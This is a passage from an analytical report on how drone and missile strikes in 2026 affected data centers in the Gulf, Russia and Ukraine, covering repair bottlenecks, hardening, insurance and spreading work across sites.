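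Waits for chips change much faster. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in early 2024 that the wait for Nvidia's H100 had dropped from 8–11 months to 3–4. Supplies were tight again in 2026, and Tom's Hardware warned that spring that chip shortages could delay Amazon's repairs unless it had spare servers in stock. In September the head of an Amazon partner company said people didn't realize how scarce computing capacity was (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A large cloud company can move servers from another region, but customers there may already be using them.

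Construction times vary just as widely. A new campus usually takes between one and several years. xAI said it installed the first 100,000 GPUs of its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an empty factory and brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. An operator with a damaged building might recover about as quickly if it could find another building, enough power and the chips.

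Skilled staff are the remaining constraint. Electricians, cooling engineers and network technicians have to rebuild the site and then test every system under load. In a war, some may have left the country or joined the armed forces, and others may refuse to work at a building that has already been attacked. Amazon's first estimates allowed time for safety checks before staff could return.

### The longest wait sets the date

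An operator can do most of this work at the same time. Builders can repair the walls while one factory makes transformers and another makes chips. The time to reopen is therefore much shorter than the sum of the waits, but it can't be shorter than the longest of them:

time to reopen = longest of the parallel waits + installation and final testing

Suppose a strike badly damages an AI data center, including its transformers, and the operator orders all the replacement equipment on the first day. The transformer wait below is close to the 2025 American average, and the other numbers are assumptions.

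| Task | Wait |
|---|---|
| Clear the debris and repair the building | 16 months |
| Receive new transformers | 30 months |
| Receive new switchgear | 12 months |
| Receive new chips | 9 months |
| Recruit specialist staff | 4 months |
| Install and test everything at the end | 4 months |

If the operator did these jobs one after another, they would take 75 months. Done in parallel, they would take 30 + 4 = 34 months. Paying extra to get the chips in three months instead of nine would not open the data center any sooner, because the chips would sit in a warehouse until the transformers arrived.

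If the operator can get spare transformers from another site in six months, rebuilding becomes the longest step, and the site reopens after 16 + 4 = 20 months. The spares save 14 months, and only faster construction would shorten the outage further.

The calculation is simplified. An operator can reopen one hall at a time, so some service may return long before the whole site is ready. If the transformers survive the strike, the 30-month wait disappears. But engineers may not know what to order until they have inspected the damage, which can take weeks if fighting continues nearby. Another strike can also destroy finished repairs. Bahrain suffered at least two more disruptions in the month after the first.

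Amazon has not published a list of the equipment it lost in the Gulf, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for its sites. At the average American delivery time, transformers ordered in March 2026 would arrive in August 2028. Amazon may well do better, since it buys equipment for data centers worldwide and can redirect some of it. But it has promised to report on Bahrain only in early 2027, almost a year after the first strike, which suggests that a full return there is not close.

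### How export controls lengthen the wait

The example assumes the operator can buy chips. Some states can't buy them, at least not openly. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Nvidia stopped selling there. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have trouble replacing the Nvidia A100s in Yandex's three supercomputers, even though Nvidia introduced that chip in 2020.

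If the controls raised the wait for chips in the example from 9 months to 36, the longest wait would be for chips instead of transformers. The site would reopen after 36 + 4 = 40 months instead of 34. If the operator had spare transformers, it would reopen after 40 months instead of 20. Export controls therefore cause the most delay when the operator could otherwise rebuild quickly.

Yandex could get around the export controls by buying through intermediaries in other countries, as other Russian companies have done, but it would pay more, might have to accept small batches and could not count on Nvidia for repairs. It could turn to Chinese chips, but it would have to adapt its software and compete with Chinese customers for the supply. Moving A100s from an undamaged site would restore one cluster but shrink another. Chips that survived a strike would be worth salvaging even after smoke or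 water damage, because they would be hard to replace.

Russia may also lack people to do the work. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many engineers left after the invasion. It cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russian AI is as much as three to five years behind American and Chinese AI.

Export controls can affect friendly states too. Since 2023 the United States has required licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE. In November 2025 it allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. An Emirati company that lost its chips in a strike might need a new license to replace them. The license would cause no delay if the United States approved it during repairs, but a refusal, or conditions that took a year to negotiate, could leave the repaired building without chips.

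## Hardening, air defense and the choice of site

Because rebuilding can take years, operators and governments have started looking for ways to keep drones out or limit the damage they do. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* notes that the usual safeguards against power cuts and small fires do not protect data centers from drones. Extra protection ranges from nets, which almost any operator can afford, to missile batteries, which only states operate.

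### Screens and barriers

The cheapest protection is a metal frame with netting stretched across it. A drone either gets caught in the mesh or explodes some distance from the building (TWZ, *Anti drone nets now being used to protect buildings in Russia*). *Frontline report* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes how Russian companies put frames over fuel tanks and pipelines at refineries, copying the cages that soldiers fit to battle tanks. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes the head of the hosting company RUVDS as saying that some data centers have begun strengthening the defenses around their outdoor equipment.

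Netting suits cooling units better than a solid wall because their fans need free airflow. Smoke screens, which Russia has also tried at other sites, look like a poor choice for a data center cooled with outside air, since the cooling system could draw the smoke into its halls.

Screens cost little compared with what they protect. The combined yearly revenue of the Russian firms that build them rose by more than 1 billion rubles (about $11 million), according to United24 Media's *Russian builders cash in as Ukrainian drone attacks drive demand*. That increase came from work at many sites, yet it equals about 0.2 percent of the price of one 100-megawatt AI data center.

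Anti-drone nets wear out and let some damage through. A critic quoted by TWZ expected nets on buildings to last three or four days. According to Defence24's *How the Russians protect refineries against drones*, the oil company Rosneft tried nets, steel cables, shipping containers and improvised walls, but admitted in leaked documents that these measures could not give complete protection. Explosions and debris could still cause harm. The Amazon site in Bahrain lost power after a drone landed outside it, so stopping a drone a few meters short may not keep a data center running.

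### Keeping a fire in one room

Internal separation can limit the loss from a drone strike to one hall, though it does not stop the drone. Builders divide the site with fire-resistant walls and doors, seal the openings around cables, and put batteries in separate rooms. Workers in Daejeon were moving batteries away from the servers for this reason when they accidentally started the 2025 fire.

After the Strasbourg fire, the local fire service reported that the destroyed building had wooden ceilings designed to resist fire for an hour and no automatic extinguishing system. Its inner courtyards, which drew in outside air for cooling, had acted as chimneys. Ventilation can therefore conflict with fire separation, and an operator that wants both may need more space and cooling equipment.

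Separation costs least when engineers include it in the original design, because adding it later means closing halls that customers are using. Unlike the other measures, it is also useful in peacetime. *Data centre fires are increasing risk for insurers* (Brown and Severs, 2026) reports a marked increase in accidental fires as the number of data centers grows.

Putting rooms behind separate walls helps less if they still depend on the same power and cooling. The insurer Allianz Commercial (2026) quotes its head of construction claims as arguing that insurers should look at how many such dependencies are concentrated in and around a building, as well as the building's value. Separation also helps less when several drones hit different parts of a site.

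### Reinforced buildings

Many data centers have steel frames, light wall panels and flat roofs, which keep out weather and burglars. Reinforced concrete can stop fragments and falling debris and, if thick enough, withstand the explosion of a small drone.

Ukraine has tried to protect its electricity grid with sandbags and stone-filled cages against debris and near misses, concrete shelters around transformers against drones, and much larger structures against missiles. It built few of the largest ones because they were so expensive. A data center is harder to enclose than a transformer because it is far bigger and has more openings for air, pipes, cables and people.

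Operators seldom publish what reinforcement costs. By Jensen Huang's figures, a one-gigawatt AI data center contains $35 billion of Nvidia equipment, and everything else costs $15 billion to $25 billion. If reinforcement added a tenth to the cost of everything else, which is only an assumption, it would cost $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, or 3 to 4 percent of the total price. An owner might accept that to protect the equipment. But concrete that stops a drone may not stop a cruise missile, the weapon Iran said it used in Bahrain in July.

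### Underground halls and the heat limit

Tens of meters of rock protect servers better than any practical wall. Several European companies run data centers in Cold War shelters. Bahnhof, for example, runs Pionen in a former civil defense shelter under Stockholm and says the site has 1.5 megawatts of backup power. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former mineral mine in western Norway, is much larger, with room for up to 200 megawatts according to its operator.

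Heat makes it difficult to go much further. A 200-megawatt site turns nearly all its power into heat and has to remove it continuously, whether in a field or inside a mountain. The surrounding rock can't absorb that heat for long. About 2 million cubic meters of rock would warm by 20°C in absorbing one day's heat from a 1,000-megawatt site, and rock conducts heat so slowly that the halls would overheat before the heat spread through that volume.

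Lefdal gets rid of its heat with cold water from a fjord. The amount of water such a system needs depends on how much heat it carries and how much the water may warm up:

water flow (m³ per second) = heat (MW) ÷ (4.2 × temperature rise in °C)

The table shows the flow each site would need if water carried away all its heat and warmed by 10°C.

| Site | Power (MW) | Water flow (m³ per second) |
|---|---|---|
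| Pionen | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Lefdal, at full size | 200 | 5 |
| Stargate, Abilene, as planned | 1,200 | 29 |
| UAE-US AI Campus, as planned | 5,000 | 119 |

The last figure is nearly twice the average flow of the Thames at London. Cooling towers need far less water because evaporation carries away more heat per liter. At Abilene's planned size, the towers would evaporate about half a cubic meter per second. But they have to release the vapor into open air, and dry coolers, which use fans instead of evaporation, need even more contact with outside air.

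An underground AI campus still needs a grid connection and cooling equipment at the surface, whether water intakes and pumps, cooling towers, or fans. If an attack damaged that equipment, the site would have to shut down, but its chips and data would probably survive. Burial could therefore turn a permanent loss into an outage, which the operator could shorten by keeping spare transformers and pumps underground.

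The method also depends on geography. Lefdal has a mine beside deep, cold water. The UAE has mountains in the north and northeast, partly along the coast, but the sea there is much warmer than a Norwegian fjord, and summer air can exceed 45°C. At full capacity, the planned Emirati campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Nearly all of that power would turn into heat that has to be removed from the campus.

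### The arithmetic of air defense

Asia Times reports that air defenses intercepted the vast majority of the thousands of missiles and drones Iran fired at the UAE, but drones reached two Amazon data centers. It describes commercial data centers as large, fairly fragile and without air defenses of their own.

A simple calculation shows how a very good defense can still fail. Suppose it stops each drone with probability p, and that what happens to one drone has no effect on the others. The chance of stopping all of n drones is p multiplied by itself n times, so:

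chance that at least one arrives = 1 − pⁿ

With p = 0.95 and n = 10, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 1 − 0.599, or about 40 percent.

| Chance of stopping each drone | 10 drones | 50 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 63% |

The defense would have to stop each of ten drones about 99 percent of the time to leave only a 10 percent risk that at least one gets through.

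The same radar, crew and weather affect every drone in an attack, so the drones' chances of getting through are correlated. A defense that stops every drone on nine nights out of ten, but only half of them on the tenth because its radar is faulty, still stops 95 percent on average. If ten drones attack each night, the chance that at least one gets through on a given night is about 10 percent, compared with 40 percent if each drone independently had a 5 percent chance. But about five get through on the bad night, so this defense may be worse for a data center that can survive one hit.

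The formula also treats p as fixed, although it drops sharply once a battery runs out of interceptors. *Russian drones swarm smaller Ukrainian power stations, data shows* (Hunder and Dutta, 2026) reports that a single wave of Russian attacks often involves hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles. On the night of the third Yandex strike, Russia's Defense Ministry claimed to have destroyed 479 drones, according to a headline carried with RBC's *«Яндекс» включил атаки БПЛА в перечень форс-мажорных обстоятельств* (2026). If the claim was true and the defenses stopped 98 percent of the drones launched that night, about ten still got through. Interceptions can also cause damage, as when debris from an Iranian missile set fire to a luxury hotel in Dubai.

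Cost usually favors the attacker. A Shahed-type drone, the kind that hit Amazon's sites, costs about $35,000, according to a 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. US Army budget documents list the newest interceptor for the Patriot air defense system at about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much. Ukrainian manufacturers sell small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars, but those can't stop a ballistic missile.

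Firing a $4 million missile at a drone makes financial sense if it prevents more than $4 million of expected damage, whatever the drone cost, and a hit on an AI data center could easily cost that much. Supply is a tighter limit than price. Lockheed Martin delivered only about 600 of these Patriot interceptors in 2025, in total, for all the countries that use them. A government has to divide its stock among cities, air bases, power stations and ports, and a data center may not be a high priority.

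### Choosing a safer place

An operator can also build farther from the enemy. Russia had 181 data centers in February 2026, with most of their capacity around Moscow and St. Petersburg, which Ukrainian drones increasingly reach. Antoniuk reports that some companies were considering moving data east of the Ural Mountains as early as 2023. Distance gives defenders more time to react. But Ukraine has greatly extended the reach of its drones since 2023, so a site chosen for its distance that year may be within range by the time it opens.

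The most closely watched case is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. It is the first phase of the five-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus. The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026.

Iran has repeatedly threatened such sites. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guards declared that the Middle East facilities of 18 American companies would be "legitimate targets". The April video about Stargate UAE showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would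 be targets if fighting resumed.

Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus. Construction of the first phase would continue with some added protection, but the rest of the campus would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering building data halls underground, and inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Other likely measures were blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) presents the campus as part of a wider Emirati shift.

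The Reuters report cites six anonymous sources, including a US official and a Western diplomat. Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the changes might affect cost and schedule. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying that work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

Two of the sources also placed the first site near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The base may bring air defenses closer, but it also puts the data center near a target Iran already wants to hit. The UAE may have picked the site for its land and power before the war made its proximity to the base a problem. With construction well under way, adding protection there is now easier than moving the data center.

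### Russia's August decree

In Russia, private companies have borne much of the cost of protection (Prokopenko, *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab*, 2026). On 24 August 2026, President Vladimir Putin gave them a further reason to spend by issuing Decree No. 604, which allows the government to take temporary control of a company's property if the company fails to protect a critical facility (The Insider, *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets*, 2026).

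The grounds for a takeover include taking security measures late or not at all, "ineffective implementation" of measures against drones, and delay in restoring a facility after an attack. The government makes the decision on the president's instructions. By default, the federal property agency then becomes the manager, with all an owner's powers except the right to sell. The decree sets no time limit.

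It names energy, communications, transport, logistics and utilities, but also allows for other facilities that officials consider especially important. According to Antoniuk, Russian media report that the new rules already affect data centers, particularly those that serve government agencies, banks and large service providers.

The threat of losing a business is a strong incentive, but it can't overcome the limits of nets and concrete. A company can't legally buy a missile battery, so it may do everything it can and still suffer a hit that officials blame on ineffective protection. The rule on slow repairs is just as difficult for data centers, because operators can't speed up transformer production or buy Nvidia's chips openly. Operators expect to spend more, and the head of RUVDS predicts that customers will eventually pay for it.

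A second decree, in November, requires owners of private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their available space and capacity for the state, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). A government commission will decide when to use this reserve. It could help public services survive the loss of a site, but it may also put government systems in more private buildings.

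### What insurers will cover

Ordinary commercial property insurance excludes damage from armed conflict because a war can damage many insured buildings in the same week. Accidental fires at different sites are mostly unrelated, so insurers can use premiums from many owners to pay the few who suffer one. Owners who want cover for war damage have to buy a separate policy from a small specialist market.

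Prices in that market rose sharply within weeks of the first strikes. Before the war, $100 million of cover in the Gulf cost $250,000 a year, or 0.25 percent of the sum insured. By early April it cost $5 million, or 5 percent, according to an executive at the insurance broker Aon quoted in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). At 5 percent, insurers that paid out only for total losses and made no profit would break even if one in 20 insured properties became a total loss each year. The real price also reflects partial damage, profit and a shortage of insurers willing to take the risk, so it overstates how likely they think a total loss is.

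The maximum coverage available fell even further. A developer could previously insure a single data center against war for up to $3 billion, but by April the executive thought the limit was "probably" $100 million, or 0.3 percent of the price of Stargate UAE. The executive also pointed out that a data center, unlike a tanker, can't be moved out of danger.

The war limit is separate from the cover available for other risks. In July the broker Willis said that insurers worldwide could offer up to $15 billion for one large data center risk (InsuranceERM, *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed*, 2026). Even this is too little for the biggest projects. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured.

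A business that depends on a damaged data center may lose income even if its own property is intact. Some insurance policies cover such losses, but McGuireWoods' *A New Risk Landscape for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's advice to policyholders, warns that insurers often dispute these claims if the link to the damaged supplier is indirect. It also finds that many policies leave unclear whether a state-backed cyberattack counts as war. A drone strike by a national army is much more clearly an act of war, so a business whose policy has an ordinary war exclusion may get nothing.

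### Yandex's contract terms

Customers may be unable to recover their losses from the data center operator. On 10 October, between the second and third strikes on its data centers, Yandex added a list of force majeure events to the user agreement for its services. Force majeure means circumstances beyond a company's control that excuse it from keeping its promises. The list includes drone attacks, other effects of military action, terrorism, natural disasters and major industrial accidents, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» добавил атаки БПЛА в список форс-мажоров* (2026).

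Yandex said that many of its services already had such terms and that it was only making them uniform. A source at the company told RBC that Russia's Civil Code covered these events anyway. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* interprets the change as a sign that Yandex had not expected drone attacks when it designed its data centers. A contract rewritten after two strikes is weak evidence of what its engineers expected years earlier, though Meduza may be right. The group's lawyers had considered drones by July, when its online marketplace excluded liability to sellers for drone and missile damage, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Market Limits Liability for Drone Attacks After Wildberries Strikes* (2026).

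Darbinyan (2026), in *Russian Companies Want To Avoid Liability for War-Related Damages*, argues that companies may be unable to escape liability through the new wording. Under Article 401 of the Civil Code, a business that breaks a contract is normally liable unless extraordinary and unavoidable circumstances made it impossible to perform. After months of strikes across Russia, a customer could argue that a drone attack was no longer extraordinary, or that Yandex could have avoided the loss by keeping a copy of the data elsewhere. Yandex could answer that the customer had chosen not to pay for a backup.

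After Ukrainian drone attacks, Yandex waived customers' fees for its cloud and office software until the end of October, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Waives Cloud and Software Fees After Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2026). A few weeks of free service would cover only a small part of the damage to a shop that lost a week of sales or its customer records.

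## Spreading computing across many sites

An operator can prepare to lose a data center even if it can't keep every drone out or insure the building for its full value. If other sites hold copies of the data and have enough spare capacity to take over the work, customers may hardly notice the damage. The 2026 strikes on Yandex and on data centers in Kyiv tested such preparations.

### How a service moves to another site

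A service can survive the loss of a building if the operator has copies of the data at another site, spare machines there, and software that sends users to them.

A live copy changes along with the original. The safest method is to confirm a payment or a saved file only after both sites have stored it, so a fire at one site doesn't erase it. This causes a delay, because a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through optical fiber to a site 1,000 kilometers away and back. A busy database can make thousands of changes a second, so operators mostly use this method between sites in the same region. Over longer distances, they usually let the copy lag by seconds or minutes and accept that a disaster would erase the newest changes.

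A backup is an older copy that the operator keeps apart from the running system. Restarting from a backup takes longer than switching to a live copy, but a backup protects against errors that the live copy would repeat, such as an accidental deletion.

To transfer users, monitoring software sends each site a test request every few seconds and redirects traffic if several go unanswered. However, a cut cable can leave requests unanswered just as a destroyed building does. If two healthy sites lose contact and both keep accepting changes, the same bank account may end up with two different balances. Many databases prevent this with a majority rule, under which sites may change records only while more than half of them can reach one another. A database with three sites can therefore keep accepting changes after losing one, and a database with five can do so after losing two. A database with six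 can also lose only two, because three is not a majority of six. After a larger loss, engineers have to intervene and check that the missing sites are down.

Operators have to prepare in advance to be able to move work between sites. SecurityLab's *Минцифры готовит резервный аэродром для серверов* (2026), a Russian report on the Yandex strikes, lists the conditions as prepared reserves, synchronized data and fast enough links between sites.

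### How much spare capacity is enough

Suppose a company has n equal sites, and each can do one unit of work. If average use is u, the total work is n × u. After an attack destroys k sites, the rest can do n − k units. They can take over all the work only if n × u is no more than n − k, so:

highest safe average use = (n − k) ÷ n

| Sites lost | Highest safe use with 6 sites | Highest safe use with 12 sites |
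|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% |

A company with six sites that wants to survive the loss of one needs 20 percent more capacity than its work requires. To survive the loss of three, it needs double the capacity its work requires. The calculation should use demand at the busiest hour of the day, since an attacker can choose when to strike.

Splitting the same computing capacity among twelve smaller sites makes losing three of them much less damaging. But each site needs its own grid connection, guards and technicians, and an attacker with enough drones can hit more sites.

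Companies rarely pay for 100 percent extra capacity because accidents seldom require it. If six sites were each down 1 percent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, three or more would be down together for only about ten minutes a year. In a war, however, an enemy can hit several sites in the same week.

An operator can also run less of its workload after losing sites. If six sites of equal size run at 80 percent of capacity and three are lost, the other three can handle 3 ÷ 4.8, or about 63 percent, of the original work. The operator could, for example, keep payments and email running and suspend video processing.

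When sites differ in size, which ones are lost matters more than how many. The surviving sites must have enough capacity for the work, so a cautious operator plans for the loss of its largest site. According to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026), the 63-megawatt Kaluga site has one and a half times the design capacity of Yandex's previous largest data center, which would put the latter at about 42 megawatts.

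If Yandex's other five sites had 42 megawatts each, the company could lose Kaluga and keep everything running as long as average use across all six sites had been no more than 77 percent (210 ÷ 273). If the other five had only 20 megawatts each, the limit would drop to 61 percent (100 ÷ 163). If Yandex lost Kaluga and two of those smaller sites, the limit would be 37 percent (60 ÷ 163). These figures are illustrations, because Yandex may not have filled Kaluga by October. The grid operator reported a maximum demand of 49 megawatts there in 2024.

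Megawatts are also an imperfect measure of spare capacity, because a hall full of GPUs is a poor substitute for the ordinary servers and drives that hold a bank's records.

### Three strikes in four days

The first Ukrainian strike on Yandex, on 8 October 2026, started a fire at the Sasovo data center and stopped all work there. The data center occupies part of a machine-tool factory, and Meduza could not tell which of them Ukraine had meant to hit. On 9 October drones disabled several modules at Kaluga. In the early hours of 11 October drones hit a site in the Vladimir region, and that site also shut down.

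Yandex regularly practiced for the loss of a data center by switching off one of its six major sites and moving the work to the others, according to a BBC News Russian report that Meduza cites. Customers still lost service on the first day, when only Sasovo was down.

A shortage of total capacity probably doesn't explain that first outage. The Sasovo site was one of Yandex Cloud's availability zones, and The Insider reports that the company told customers there to move to other zones. At the same time, Yandex restricted the creation of new databases and virtual machines (rented, software-defined computers). Customers with a copy already running in another zone could switch to it, but the rest needed to start new machines just when Yandex was limiting them. Such limits can keep a rush of customers from overloading the surviving zones, but they can also result from damage to the software that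 starts machines, as in the Gulf.

After the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode because of problems in a second zone. Even customers who had paid for copies in both zones could now be affected. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took the emergency mode as a sign that Yandex had run out of spare capacity.

By then Yandex had lost two whole sites and part of a third. If its six sites were equal in size, between 50 and 67 percent of its capacity remained, and it could have carried on normally only if its average use had been below that remaining capacity. A company that prepares to lose one of six equal sites can use up to 83 percent of its total capacity. Murtazin's explanation therefore fits the drills, but outsiders cannot confirm it because Yandex has not published how much capacity it was using before the attack.

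Yandex had to look for space in other data centers. SecurityLab reports that Russia's digital ministry helped with the search and that Yandex had moved its most important services to reserve sites by 14 October. The minister, Maksut Shadayev, credited the move to reserves the company had already prepared. He did not identify the other data centers or say how many systems had moved.

The company advised cloud customers to arrange backup capacity with three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud. Selectel's own data centers are in Moscow and St. Petersburg, and K2Cloud lists zones only in those two cities. Customers who followed the advice gained a second provider, but often in a region that Ukraine could also reach, as the later strike on VK's server farm showed.

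### What Yandex has recovered

Yandex restored most of its services long before it could repair its buildings. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reports that the key functions of all services were working again by 29 October. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that engineers were still restoring the rest in November.

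Yandex Disk, where people store photos and documents, recovered in stages. Users could reach 96 percent of its data by 28 October, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026). Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 99.55 percent by 19 November, and that Yandex had told users a file they couldn't open was not necessarily lost. On 2 December Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported 99.99 percent. All these figures come from Yandex and measure access to data, not how much computing capacity has returned.

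Some Yandex Cloud customers lost data permanently. On 10 November Yandex announced that it had restored 97.16 percent of customer data and could not recover the other 2.84 percent. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, over a hundred times what South Korea's civil servants lost in the Daejeon fire. Yandex blamed critical damage to equipment and the lack of backups, and said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing.

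Before the attack, customers had to turn on those backups themselves. Yandex now turns them on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can opt out, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Default backups cost far less than a concrete roof and would probably have prevented much of the permanent loss if stored at a different site.

Replacing the damaged equipment will take longer. Experts told Kommersant in October that they expected it to take about six months, until roughly April 2027. Until the equipment arrives, Yandex may have little spare computing capacity to absorb another strike. Meduza reports that the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

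Yandex is spreading its cloud over a growing number of independent sites in Russia's regions. Smaller sites may be harder for an enemy to find, especially if Yandex rents space in buildings with other tenants. On the day of the first strike, the news outlet Verstka discovered that Yandex had blurred its four cloud data centers on its own map service, but their locations were public from other sources.

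### The supercomputers that survived

Two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. It was unclear from early reports what had happened to them, and they would have been hard to replace. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but later fell to between 101st and 200th, partly because sanctions made it difficult to upgrade.

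On 26 October Yandex announced that all three of its supercomputers were undamaged. It had removed them from their old sites and was setting them up at new ones, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026). If the company's account is accurate, export controls will delay Yandex's AI work less than analysts feared right after the strikes.

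The move was practical because the three machines are small. They contain fewer than 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips in about 470 servers, which a small convoy of trucks can carry. Moving a campus's hundreds of thousands of chips would be a far larger job, and few empty buildings would have enough power and cooling for them.

Yandex plans to keep the supercomputers apart from now on, which prevents a single strike from destroying two. Separating them reduces performance only slightly, because each is a cluster that can train a model by itself.

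### Kyiv's smaller data centers

Russia damaged about ten data centers in Kyiv in September 2026, according to Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi, quoted by Pervak in *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*. Russia's Defense Ministry claimed that the centers handled intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. By early October the strikes had hit facilities of at least eight companies, some more than once.

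The results varied greatly between companies. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that a strike on 25 September damaged a Datagroup data center in an office building. Datagroup said all its services kept running from backup sites. A day later, Russia hit a Cosmonova data center in another office building, which had to shut down, interrupting several television channels.

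Other companies were only partly prepared. The hosting company CityHost lost some of its equipment in an attack. It had backups but was still trying to get them running on machines abroad and could not say how long this would take, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). Its customers had to wait even though their data may have been safe.

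The Kyiv data center used by another hosting company, MiroHost, was destroyed. The company's founder said that about 95 percent of its clients operated outside Ukraine and noticed no change. He could not give a recovery date for the rest.

Copies elsewhere also don't help people whose internet connection runs through a damaged building. The provider Crazy Network said that a missile hit a data center where networks exchange traffic, and that subscribers in Kyiv, Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region lost their connections.

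*The coming compute war in Ukraine* (Kaluderovic, 2026) reports that Ukraine has about 58 data centers. If that figure is right, Russia damaged about a sixth of them in one month, all in one city. Ukraine struck far fewer buildings in Russia, but much of the Russian internet depended on those few. An office building in Kyiv holds much less computing equipment than a Yandex campus, and its loss affects fewer customers at once.

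### Keeping data in another country

Ukraine had already moved much of its most important data abroad. Its laws once required state bodies to keep their main databases inside the country, but parliament relaxed the rules in February 2022, days before the full-scale invasion. An early Russian missile attack then hit a government data center, according to Microsoft.

Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices to Ukraine, and officials filled them with land records, tax files and other databases. By mid-2022, more than ten petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data from ministries, universities, companies and individuals had reached Western clouds. Carrying the devices across the border was much quicker than sending the data over a network. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would need about three months of continuous use to send ten petabytes.

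Kaluderovic calls the transfer brilliant crisis management but argues that it replaced one weakness with another, because Ukraine now depends on network links that Russia can jam or cut. A unit that coordinates drones often can't wait an hour for its connection to return, as a tax office can. Kaluderovic therefore proposes keeping large-scale storage and AI training abroad, with protected data centers inside Ukraine for work that can't tolerate delay and small computing units near the front.

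Storing data abroad also protects it only from enemies that cannot or will not attack the host country. A government that kept its only backups in Amazon's Bahrain region would have lost them in 2026.

In 2017, Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to open what both countries call a data embassy, a set of Estonian government servers in a Luxembourg data center. The servers hold copies of databases the state would need if it lost control of its territory, such as the population, land and business registers. The agreement gives the premises protections similar to those of an embassy, so Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's permission.

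Estonia owns its servers in Luxembourg, while Ukraine mostly rents space from foreign companies. The Estonian arrangement gives the government more control but takes years to negotiate and covers a small selection of data. Ukraine's took a few months and could grow as more agencies joined. Neither legal arrangement physically protects the servers from missiles, so much of their protection comes from distance and the host country's alliances.

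Yandex has had its own servers in Kazakhstan since 2024, but it can't simply move its customers there. Russian law requires companies to keep their main databases of Russian citizens' personal data inside Russia, so foreign sites are mainly useful for storing copies.

### Answering AI requests from many sites

An AI company can serve a model from many sites fairly easily, because each request is independent and a site needs only the weights and enough chips. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about 13 minutes. Keeping a copy at every site costs almost nothing compared with the chips.

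The spare-capacity rule still applies, but an AI company has more ways to reduce the load. It can give shorter answers, use a smaller model or limit free accounts for a while. It can also stop training and use those chips to answer requests, if they suit the work. A company that normally uses half its chips for training and half for answering requests could lose half of the total and still serve everyone if all the remaining chips can answer requests, though its next model would arrive later.

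### Why training needs fast links

Training is harder to divide because the chips work on one shared set of weights. In the usual method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. It then calculates a gradient, a proposed correction for every weight. The groups average their gradients, apply the same change and begin the next step. A long run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times or more.

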